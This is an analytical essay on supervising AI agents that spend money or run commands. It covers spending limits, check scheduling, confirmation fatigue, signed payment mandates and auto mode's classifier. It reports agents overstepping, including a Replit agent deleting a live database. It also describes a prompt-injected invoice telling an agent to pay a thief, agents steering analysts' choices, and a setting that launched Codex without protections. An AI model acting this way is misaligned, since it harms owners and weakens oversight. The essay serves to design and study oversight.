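A similar exemption covers contactless card payments. The European Banking Authority's *Currency conversion of the EUR thresholds contained in the RTS* gives the limit as €50 per payment, again with a cap on the running total.

A spending threshold also needs a rule for which payments count together. In the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asked whether the limits applied to a whole account or to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers counted separately. Separate counts are risky with agents, because ten agents with a $100 allowance each can spend $1,000 of the same person's money without asking. Popov argues that an agent shouldn't be able to reset its count by moving spending to another channel or handing it to a second agent.

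The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote on a package to replace the current law for 14 December 2026. If it passes, most of the new provisions won't apply before late 2028 or 2029, so the present limits should remain in use until then. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 And PSR*, providers will have to let customers set their own transaction limits, which could help people who give an agent access to a payment account.

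European law is a precedent only for how to count payments toward the threshold. Authentication establishes who is paying, but a confirmation request should also prompt the person to consider whether the payment is a good idea, since a customer who has proved their identity can still approve a duplicate order.

Popov proposes a "risk budget", which caps what an agent can spend on an untested idea before it must wait for good results or fresh approval. In his example, an advertiser's agent has a budget of $200,000 and spends $1,000 of it each hour on a new combination of adverts. The first useful sales figures take 48 hours, by which time the agent has committed $48,000. A risk budget of, say, $12,000 would pause the spending after 12 hours. This suits spending whose value nobody can judge at the time of purchase, though a slow test may leave the agent idle for days.

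### When to check a long task

The expected-cost rule applies to one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil every later step, so the timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models the timing as a problem of saving the user's time.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing images. They mostly followed the same routine. They looked at the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it repeated the remaining steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

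The model turns this routine into a recursion, a formula that works out the best plan for a long task from the best plans for shorter ones. Let T(i) be the least time the user can expect to spend once they know that the first i steps are correct. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time is the sum of:

1. the time to confirm the result at step j
2. the chance that steps i + 1 to j are all correct, multiplied by T(j)
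3. for each step m that could contain the first mistake, the chance that it does, multiplied by the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, explain the correction, redo steps m to j, and finish from there, which takes T(m − 1)

The program calculates this sum for every possible j and chooses the smallest. It starts at the end of the task, where the only option is to check the last step, and works backwards.

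Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with five steps that have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out the time to explain corrections, because the user has to explain every mistake no matter when the checks take place.

If the first four steps are correct, one step remains, with a 15% chance of error. The user spends one unit on the check. An error adds one unit for inspection, one for redoing the step, and another round of the same:

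T(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + T(4))

The solution is about 1.53 units. With two steps left, checking after each would take 3.06 units on average and checking once at the end would take 2.39, so it is better to wait.

The same calculation for the whole task puts the first check after step 2, because the first two steps are the least reliable. If both are correct, the agent can run to the end. If the user finds a mistake in step 2, the agent redoes that step and the next check comes after step 3. On average, this schedule takes about 7.5 units of the user's time, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

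To test the model, the researchers asked 48 people to supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The model's schedule reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred it. It shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by only 2% when the mistake came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

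Users would probably save less than the 13.54% in practice. Each participant had only one trial without an error, separate from the paired trials, so the comparison seems to include only runs that went wrong. At the success rates the researchers assumed, 87.5% to 93% a step, about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and the extra checks in those runs would only add time. The researchers based those rates on their own early runs with agents. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

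A more serious limitation for high-impact actions is that the model counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. In a simulation of a 16-step task with 99% reliability at each step, the best schedule had a single check at the end. Such a task has about a 15% chance of containing a mistake, which is acceptable when the agent is editing a picture. But if step 3 pays $50,000 to the wrong account, a check after step 16 comes too late. If the payment has a 1% chance of being wrong and a check catches 80% of errors, asking just before the payment prevents an average loss of $400. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest including losses other than time in the model and requiring checks before high-stakes actions.

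They also assume that a user who checks a faulty result always notices the fault. In their first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they had little else to do.

The two methods can work together. The expected-cost rule can identify the steps that need approval before they happen, and the scheduling model can place further checks among the steps the agent can redo.

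### Estimating rare harm

The hardest quantity to estimate is usually p, because an agent may take thousands of actions before one causes serious harm. But the owner often needs only a rough estimate. If the catch rate is 80% and each request costs $2, asking about a $20,000 transfer is worthwhile if more than one transfer in 8,000 is harmful. Asking about a $20 purchase is worthwhile only if more than one in eight is. An owner who believes the true rate lies well between those figures can have the agent ask about the transfer and not the purchase, without knowing the rate exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* makes a similar point about Chow's rule, that if the limit is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the machine is 88% or 96% sure.

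For actions in between, a clean record doesn't show that the risk is zero. If none of 1,000 similar actions caused harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of actions). An owner who assumed a rate of zero would never have the agent ask, but a cautious owner who used 0.3% would have it ask about losses above $833.

Another method is to start with a guess and adjust it as evidence arrives. Zhou and colleagues suggest doing this for the success rate of each step, starting from published benchmarks. For harm, an owner might start as if they had already seen one harmful action in 200. After 1,000 harmless actions, the estimate would be one in 1,200, and the threshold would rise from $500 to $3,000. If one of those 1,000 had been harmful, the estimate would be two in 1,200 and the threshold would be $1,500. Because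 a single harmful action halves the threshold here, the owner should be wary of figures that look precise.

Refused requests provide more data than disasters do on how often an agent proposes harmful actions, but the owner has to allow for the ones that reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers correctly refused four requests out of 1,000. If they catch 80% of harmful requests, about five were harmful. If they catch 13.6%, about 29 were. An owner who assumes that reviewers catch everything will think the agent is safer than it is, especially if the reviewers are careless.

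The possible loss is easier to limit than to predict. A hard cap of $1,000 that takes effect promptly sets a maximum for wasted spending, and a tested backup similarly limits the loss from a deletion. Without such limits, the average loss from past mistakes can be misleading. If nine in ten mistakes cost $50 and one in ten costs $9,000, the long-run average is $945, but there is a 59% chance that the first five mistakes all cost $50 and the owner sees an average of only $50.

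All these estimates contain errors, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when software estimates its confidence from data. One alternative is to fix the number of requests instead of the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier method that keeps the share of rejected cases below a chosen limit, and Chow considered something similar in 1957. An owner who thinks a reviewer can handle ten requests a day could rank last month's actions by estimated chance of harm multiplied by loss, then set the threshold where it would have produced ten requests a day. This works even if every estimate is three times too high, as long as the ranking is about right. If an eleventh action exceeds the threshold in one day, the harness should still hold it for review, because checks are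 especially important when there are unusually many risky actions.

The past rate of harm is a poor guide when somebody is trying to cause it. An agent may handle 10,000 invoices correctly and then read one that contains instructions to pay a thief. If the agent pays, the thief will send more. The owner should assume a much higher chance of harm than the past rate when an agent pays a new recipient after reading outside text.

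## Confirmation fatigue and the evidence for it

Confirmation fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many requests that are nearly all harmless, which leads them to catch a smaller share of the harmful ones. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of the phrase because it covers only a decline. It excludes someone who never read the requests and someone who reads a dangerous command carefully without understanding it, although both will approve the command.

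### Four possible causes

At least four things could make a person less attentive to confirmation requests. The first is habituation, a weaker response to something that keeps repeating. After seeing the same dialogue box a hundred times, a person may click "approve" before taking in the text. The second is the rarity of harmful requests. If none of the last 200 requests was harmful, there seems little reason to search the next one for a problem. The third is trust, when the person judges that the agent has done good work so far and probably will again. The fourth is workload, when the person has too many requests, or too much else to do, to give each one enough time.

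The causes call for different remedies, and each makes a prediction of its own.

| Cause | What should make misses more common | What should bring attention back |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Seeing the same dialogue many times | A break, or a dialogue that looks different |
| Rarity | A very low share of harmful requests | A higher share of harmful requests, real or planted |
| Trust | A long record of good work by the agent | A visible mistake by the agent |
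| Workload | Many requests at once, or other work to do | Fewer requests, or more time for each |

Four things could each make a developer catch fewer harmful requests as a session goes on, and in ordinary work they happen together. By the sixtieth request, the developer has seen the same box sixty times, probably met no harmful request, watched the agent succeed repeatedly and worked for an hour or more. Telling these causes apart takes an experiment that changes one and holds the others constant.

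### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large and fairly direct measurement. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

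The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, uses a second model to check each action before it runs, and it blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers refused six that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
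|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused just 5% of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. For an owner who pays $2 per confirmation request and expects one action in 200 to be harmful, asking is worthwhile when the possible loss is above about $2,350 at a 17% catch rate, or $8,000 at 5%.

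### How much of the failure was fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the definition of confirmation fatigue, but it explains little of the overall result. If every tester had stayed at 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. The decline within sessions therefore accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Testers were already missing 83% of the commands early on, when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or never regarded the prompts as part of their job.

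Part of the decline could also come from differences between testers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If fast clickers were more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared, careless testers would be overrepresented in the late group. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that group either. With 40 testers, a 5% catch rate would mean two catches, and the true rate could be almost 17%. With 100 testers, it would mean five catches, the true rate would probably be no higher than 11%, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the decline.

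The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, so a dangerous command threatened none of their own files, and investigating it only delayed them. A developer with a live database might have read more closely. But knowing about the evaluation should have made the testers more careful, as people tend to be when they think someone is watching.

Anthropic published the result while making auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans, so it had a commercial interest in a low human score and a high automated one. It also designed the comparison and did not release the commands' wording. An independent repeat would therefore be useful, though only a large bias could reverse a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

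The comparison also leaves out mistaken refusals, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that an earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so auto mode probably didn't reach 89% by refusing indiscriminately. That earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the difference between that 17% and the 11% missed in the later test could easily be due to chance.

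The bigger problem with applying the 1,053-person test to spending decisions is that its planted commands were clearly dangerous. Starting five large servers isn't dangerous in itself, and whether it is a mistake depends on the owner's budget and purpose. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people have to take part in such decisions because only the user knows what the user wants. Anthropic's analysis gives this some support, because in most of the misses the company examined in March, the automated reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The 1,053-person test therefore compared people with software on cases that suit the software. People may do relatively better when harm depends on what they intended, provided they read the request.

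### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but people who read carefully would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and five are harmful. An attentive reviewer refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones because they want the work done differently. A careless reviewer refuses one harmful request and, more or less at random, 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, though their catch rates are 100% and 20%. When harmful requests are this rare, the approval rate barely depends on how many of them a person catches. To tell the two reviewers apart, a test has to include requests already known to be harmful, so the planted command is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate.

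The March post gave an approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, refusals fell by more than half in five months, from 7% to 3%. The drop could be due to users growing careless or to a better model proposing fewer bad commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything that appears on the screen. They reject only about 3% of commands, but this difference doesn't show that they read plans more carefully. A plan is an early proposal about how to do a task, so users have many reasons to want changes, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. A user who read both equally carefully would reject them at these rates if four plans in ten and three commands in a hundred needed changes.

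The way people avoid prompts is more informative. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. These users may be alert but have decided that the prompts aren't worth the interruption. The catch rate for the actions they exempt is zero. The 97% figure also covers only requests that still reach someone.

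Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The gap also depends on how many harmless sessions the software flags in each mode, so it could widen or shrink even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

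### What developers report about their own approvals

Academic surveys avoid the vendor's conflict of interest but rely on self-reports. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

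A third of the respondents also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people don't always notice or admit such a change.

Among the respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If people really work this way, paying little attention to routine commands does little harm. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command in the middle of routine work, which should have prompted a closer check. The two groups may differ in how careful they are. People may also not read far enough to recognise which requests are dangerous and need extra attention.

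Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. General carelessness doesn't explain this well, because developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote were about as likely to do it as the rest (61% compared with 67%, a difference small enough to be chance).

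Among developers, 36% often approved access to the internet, outside APIs or connected tools without close review, a larger share than for any other type of action. Agents buy paid services through the same channels. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

Ignorance of the risks doesn't seem to be the reason either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Training on the dangers of agents may therefore do little to improve the catch rate.

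These figures may not apply to developers in general. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people had completed the survey implausibly fast.

### When harmful requests are common

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to testing causes. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages.

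The 34 participants in Yan's study who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, more than four times the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. Yan's participants had no more at stake, since the assistant touched no real accounts. Indifference alone is therefore a poor explanation for the testers' low rate. But supervising the assistant was the participants' whole task, the requests described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, which soon gave participants reason to look for more. Any of these differences could have raised their catch rate.

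Some of the misses also weren't really lapses, since 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the group blocked about 68% of the excessive actions.

In another version, 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: allow, ask or never. They mostly chose "ask", and received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the excessive actions put to them, compared with 40% in the group that saw every request, which suggests that fewer requests don't always mean more attention.

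This result doesn't show that reducing requests makes people careless. Eighteen requests in a session of about 11 minutes are too few to cause much fatigue, and Yan recruited some members of the group with rules later, without random assignment. People who had chosen "ask" may also have felt that they had already half agreed. But the result is a reason not to judge a permission system by the number of prompts it removes.

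### Rare targets in visual search

The effect of rarity is easiest to isolate in laboratory searches, because the experimenter can change how often a target appears while keeping everything else the same. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects on a cluttered display. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. They gave up sooner when they expected to find nothing, even though the pictures were no harder.

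Training doesn't remove the problem. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport security screeners also missed more targets when the targets were rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that people who see the same low rate of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their mistakes may coincide. Suppose a company requires two approvals, and each reviewer misses 30% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 9% of harmful requests get past both, but the figure could be close to 30% if they tend to miss the same ones.

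An agent's harmful actions may be even rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment, so rarity probably contributes to missed commands. But rarity alone can't easily explain a 13.6% catch rate, because Wolfe's participants still found 70% of the rarest targets. They knew what they were looking for and had no other task, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do and hadn't been asked to look for a dangerous command.

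### Repeated warnings in the brain and the browser

Habituation has good support from studies that followed the same people over time. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed people security warnings on five consecutive workdays while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered partly between days. It fell less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. The rarity of threats and people's workload don't explain this smaller decline, because a new colour or layout doesn't change how common threats are or how much work people have.

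The same researchers then ran a three-week field experiment with warnings that appeared when people installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was again smaller when the warnings' appearance varied. This task is closer to approving an agent's actions than the scanner task was, because participants had to decide whether to go ahead. The overnight recovery suggests that an agent's user may read the first requests of the morning more carefully than the last ones of the evening.

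People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, and just under a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove its identity, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

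Wang and colleagues write that users click through more than 90% of certificate warnings without reading them. Akhawe and Felt's field data don't support this claim, even for Chrome. Clicking through a warning also doesn't prove that the user didn't read it.

The pattern suggests that people learn which warnings deserve attention. Certificate warnings often result from a harmless configuration error, while malware warnings are usually correct. The difference between the browsers suggests that habituation and design also matter. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and by default it remembered the sites a user had accepted, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings.

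A browser warns only when it has detected a possible problem, whereas many agents ask before every command of a certain type, even though most of those commands are harmless. If 70% of users continue past a certificate warning, users will probably give an agent's routine requests even less attention.

### Reminders in clinics

A study of medical software suggests that the number of messages contributes more to alert fatigue than the amount of work does. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The software showed drug alerts, such as warnings about risky combinations, and reminders about recommended care.

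Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit. If this effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Acceptance also became 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept the software's advice.

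By analogy, an agent's owner would count the requests within each task and the share that are repeats, and worry less about the length of the reviewer's day. A reviewer who gets 40 requests from one task may do worse than one who gets 40 from ten tasks.

The researchers also looked for a gradual decline in responses to newly introduced reminders, as habituation would predict, and found none. This conflicts with the brain and phone studies only if acceptance is a good measure of attention. A doctor may read a reminder properly and reject it because the patient had the test last month. Attention can then fall without changing the doctor's answer. Reminders also contain details about a particular patient, which may slow habituation, while an agent's permission prompts tend to look alike.

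Like approval rates for agents, acceptance rates for the software's advice don't show which answers were right. But a clinician who stops paying attention tends to dismiss the advice and carry on with the original plan, while an inattentive user of an agent tends to approve the action.

### Trust, and checks that miss the fault

There is less experimental evidence on trust in agents. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from October 2026, describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 50 experienced data analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers had told the agent to argue for one of two reasonable options, chosen at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Of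 those who had already stated a preference for the other option, 60% changed their minds.

Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts were responding to its arguments as well as its reputation. The experiment shows that an agent can influence experts' judgement, but not that they would approve a harmful action. Still, an agent that explains why it needs five large servers may be harder to refuse than one that just asks for them.

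Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, which fits the idea that trust reduces scrutiny. But they also cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. Some people who stop reading requests may have switched to watching the work. That can help them catch slow mistakes, such as an agent heading in the wrong direction, but they can't interrupt in time to stop a payment that goes out in a second.

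None of the four causes explains why a person who checks carefully can still get it wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent's work, some of which contained defects that produced no visible error. They kept running tests and inspecting outputs but never obtained the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied a lot.

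Similarly, a reviewer of a spending request may confirm that $5.67 an hour is the normal price for a server and approve it without learning that the agent has already started five. Rest, a lighter workload or a redesigned dialogue box would not help that reviewer, because the request left out the number of servers already started.

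## Ways to ask less often and still review the important steps

An owner can reduce confirmation requests by giving permission in advance, approving a whole plan at once, or letting software check the routine steps. Suppose an agent has to transcribe 600 hours of recorded interviews by Friday. The job should cost $375: $300 for a transcription service at $0.50 per recorded hour, $30 for 60 hours of a small server at $0.50 an hour, and $45 for a glossary of technical terms. The agent sends the recordings in 60 batches. If the harness holds every paid step for approval, the owner has to answer 62 requests. At $2 each, these cost $124, a third of the price of the job, while refusing a bad batch saves only $5.

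### A budget, a list of suppliers and an expiry date

With pre-authorisation, the owner answers one request at the start. The owner might, for example, let the agent spend up to $400 with three named suppliers until 6 pm on Friday. The harness lets a payment through if it meets all the conditions and holds it otherwise. An agent stuck in a loop can't spend more than $400, and one that finds a different transcription service has to ask before using it.

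The expiry date matters because jobs rarely use their whole budget. This one should leave $25. If a similar job runs every week and the leftovers never expire, after a year the agent can spend $1,300 that nobody remembers approving.

Pre-authorisation limits the loss, but nobody reviews the individual steps. If the agent transcribes the wrong folder, all 60 payments still meet the conditions and the owner loses $300. The owner should therefore approve a sum only if they can afford to lose all of it. Permission to pay the transcription service shouldn't cover anything else, such as deleting the recordings afterwards.

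Claude Code has a mode that relies on permission given in advance. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the harness runs reads and whatever the user has already approved, and refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt. This suits scripts that run overnight, because the session never waits for an answer. But the user has to approve every step the agent will need beforehand, because the agent can't ask for a missing one.

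### Signed spending mandates

A permission stored in the owner's own harness means nothing to a shop, which can't tell whether a customer really told an agent to buy something. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, turns the permission into a signed document, called a mandate, that the shop can check. One mandate covers what the agent may buy and another covers how it may pay. As AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes it, a purchase made while the user is away goes roughly like this:

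1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts the conditions, such as two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the conditions to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The result is an "open" mandate, because it doesn't yet name a particular purchase.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase, the shop signs the basket, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for that basket with its own key.
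4. The shop checks the basket against the user's conditions. The company that holds the card details checks the payment before releasing them.
5. Both sides return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The checks in step 4 must run in ordinary code, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that software can check, including a range for each payment, a total budget for repeated payments and a set of permitted payees.

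AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. In the documentation's example, the open mandate allows one pair of gold trainers from one shop and lasts an hour, and the agent signs for a $199 pair after 19 seconds. The specification also bars an agent from presenting a second open mandate until it has received a rejection for the first, which should prevent duplicate orders like the $400 dataset bought twice. This rule is addressed to the agent, but the card company is better placed to enforce it because it sees every payment.

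A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request can require the user to come back and confirm. This is useful when the conditions are vaguer than the user realised.

Mandates work better for purchases with a basket and a price than for metered services, where nobody knows the total when a server starts. The transcription agent could use a mandate to buy $300 of prepaid credit, but a mandate would not have helped the DN42 operator, because AWS charged a card on file for whatever the agent used.

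There is also little evidence yet of how mandates work in practice. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, in April 2026. In July, Lumar, a web analytics company, still classed the protocol's adoption as early pilots, with no verified use by an outside company in live commerce. Nobody has published data on how often users sign conditions that are too broad.

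OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet instead asks the user to approve every purchase. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the payment by face or fingerprint. That is reasonable for a sweater or a hotel room, but if the transcription agent paid for each batch this way, the owner would again face dozens of requests.

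### How permissions widen

The main objection to pre-authorisation is that people keep adding permissions and seldom remove them. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users in June 2026 had a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with a programming language such as Python, which is much the same because a Python program can delete files or rent servers.

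Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those who write rules. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who writes a rule writes one this broad. If they refer to rule writers, about a quarter of all users have such a rule, which is still high for a permission that leaves almost nothing to review. Also, 62% of users have either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

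Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff also let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off.

Wang and colleagues argue that the software's design encourages this. Each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and no mechanism narrows it again. They attribute a July 2025 incident in which a Replit agent deleted a live database to settings that gave it write access to live systems during development work.

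Spending permissions can widen without anyone raising a limit. Suppose the owner allows $300 for each of three suppliers, for a total of $900. Adding a fourth supplier raises the total to $1,200, although the person who added it may have considered only whether the supplier was trustworthy. Dakota, a payments company, accepts a new payee only if the rule caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unspent budget. Removing a payee is always allowed.

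Software can also suspend old permissions. When a user switches Claude Code to auto mode, the harness suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. The broad rules return when the user leaves auto mode, so this only pauses the widening of permissions. Putting an expiry date on every permission would be more thorough, but the agent would have to ask again whenever a still-useful permission expired.

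### One approval for a whole plan

A plan lets the owner judge together steps that would look harmless one at a time. Five separate requests to start a server at a normal price might each seem fine, but an owner who sees five servers in one plan can ask why one isn't enough. For the transcription job, the plan might list the service, server, glossary, recordings folder, transcript location and expected total of $375. At $60 an hour for the owner's time, a five-minute review costs $5 instead of $124.

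In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs commands to explore the problem, then writes a plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back or approve it, and the harness normally blocks changes to the code until the user approves. Users turn down 39% of plans, so many evidently use the option to reject, though the rate may not show how closely they read. No study has yet compared how many harmful steps people catch when they review a plan and when they review each action separately.

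But an agent may depart from the plan, sometimes for good reasons, such as discovering after planning that a file is corrupt or a service is down. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about permissions in general, that new sub-goals appear during a task and nobody can specify everything at the start. Asking about every departure would bring back the requests that the plan was meant to replace, so the harness needs a way to identify the departures that matter.

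| Departure | Example | Ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | Poor recordings need a second pass, which would take the total from $375 to $425 | Yes, because the total would exceed the approved $400 |
| New destination | The service is down, and the agent wants to send the recordings to a different company | Yes, even if the other company is cheaper |
| Deletion | The disk is full, and the agent wants to delete last month's transcripts | Yes, unless the agent created the files for this job |
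| Repetition | The agent starts a second server while the first is still running | Yes |
| Order or method | The agent transcribes the shortest recordings first | No |

The agent should ask for approval of the plan again if the destination changes, because a new destination changes who receives the money or the data. The interviews may be confidential, and the owner agreed to share them with only one company. For deletions, auto mode's default rules offer a sensible threshold. They let the agent delete the exact jobs it created in the same session, but block it from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session began.

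The harness should compare the approved sum with the projected total as well as with the money already spent. Suppose the first ten batches cost $80 instead of $50. At that rate, all 60 will cost $480, and the server and glossary bring the total to $555. The harness can then ask the owner while most of the money is unspent. If it only enforces the $400 limit, the agent stops after 40 batches, and the owner has to choose between paying more and leaving a third of the interviews untranscribed.

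Someone has to build this comparison. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving a plan in Claude Code switches the session to a different permission mode, such as auto mode or manual approval of each edit. Neither mode includes a budget or a list of suppliers taken from the plan. If a user starts Claude Code with permissions bypassed, the harness doesn't enforce the ban on changes during planning, and the plan is no more binding than any other instruction to the model.

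A better arrangement would store the plan's costs, destinations and deletions in a form that ordinary code can check. AP2 already does this for shopping baskets. The shop's software matches each item in the basket to an entry in the user's mandate, checks the quantities and doesn't let any entry count twice. The same check would allow the transcription agent one server and make it ask before adding a second.

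### How auto mode checks an action

Even a good plan leaves hundreds of commands that nobody has looked at. Auto mode passes many of these to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. The harness looks for a matching rule written by the user or their company. A deny rule stops the action, an ask rule sends it to a person, and a narrow allow rule lets it run.
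2. If no rule matches, the harness lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from a few protected ones such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. The classifier receives everything else. It sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is "block", it considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step.
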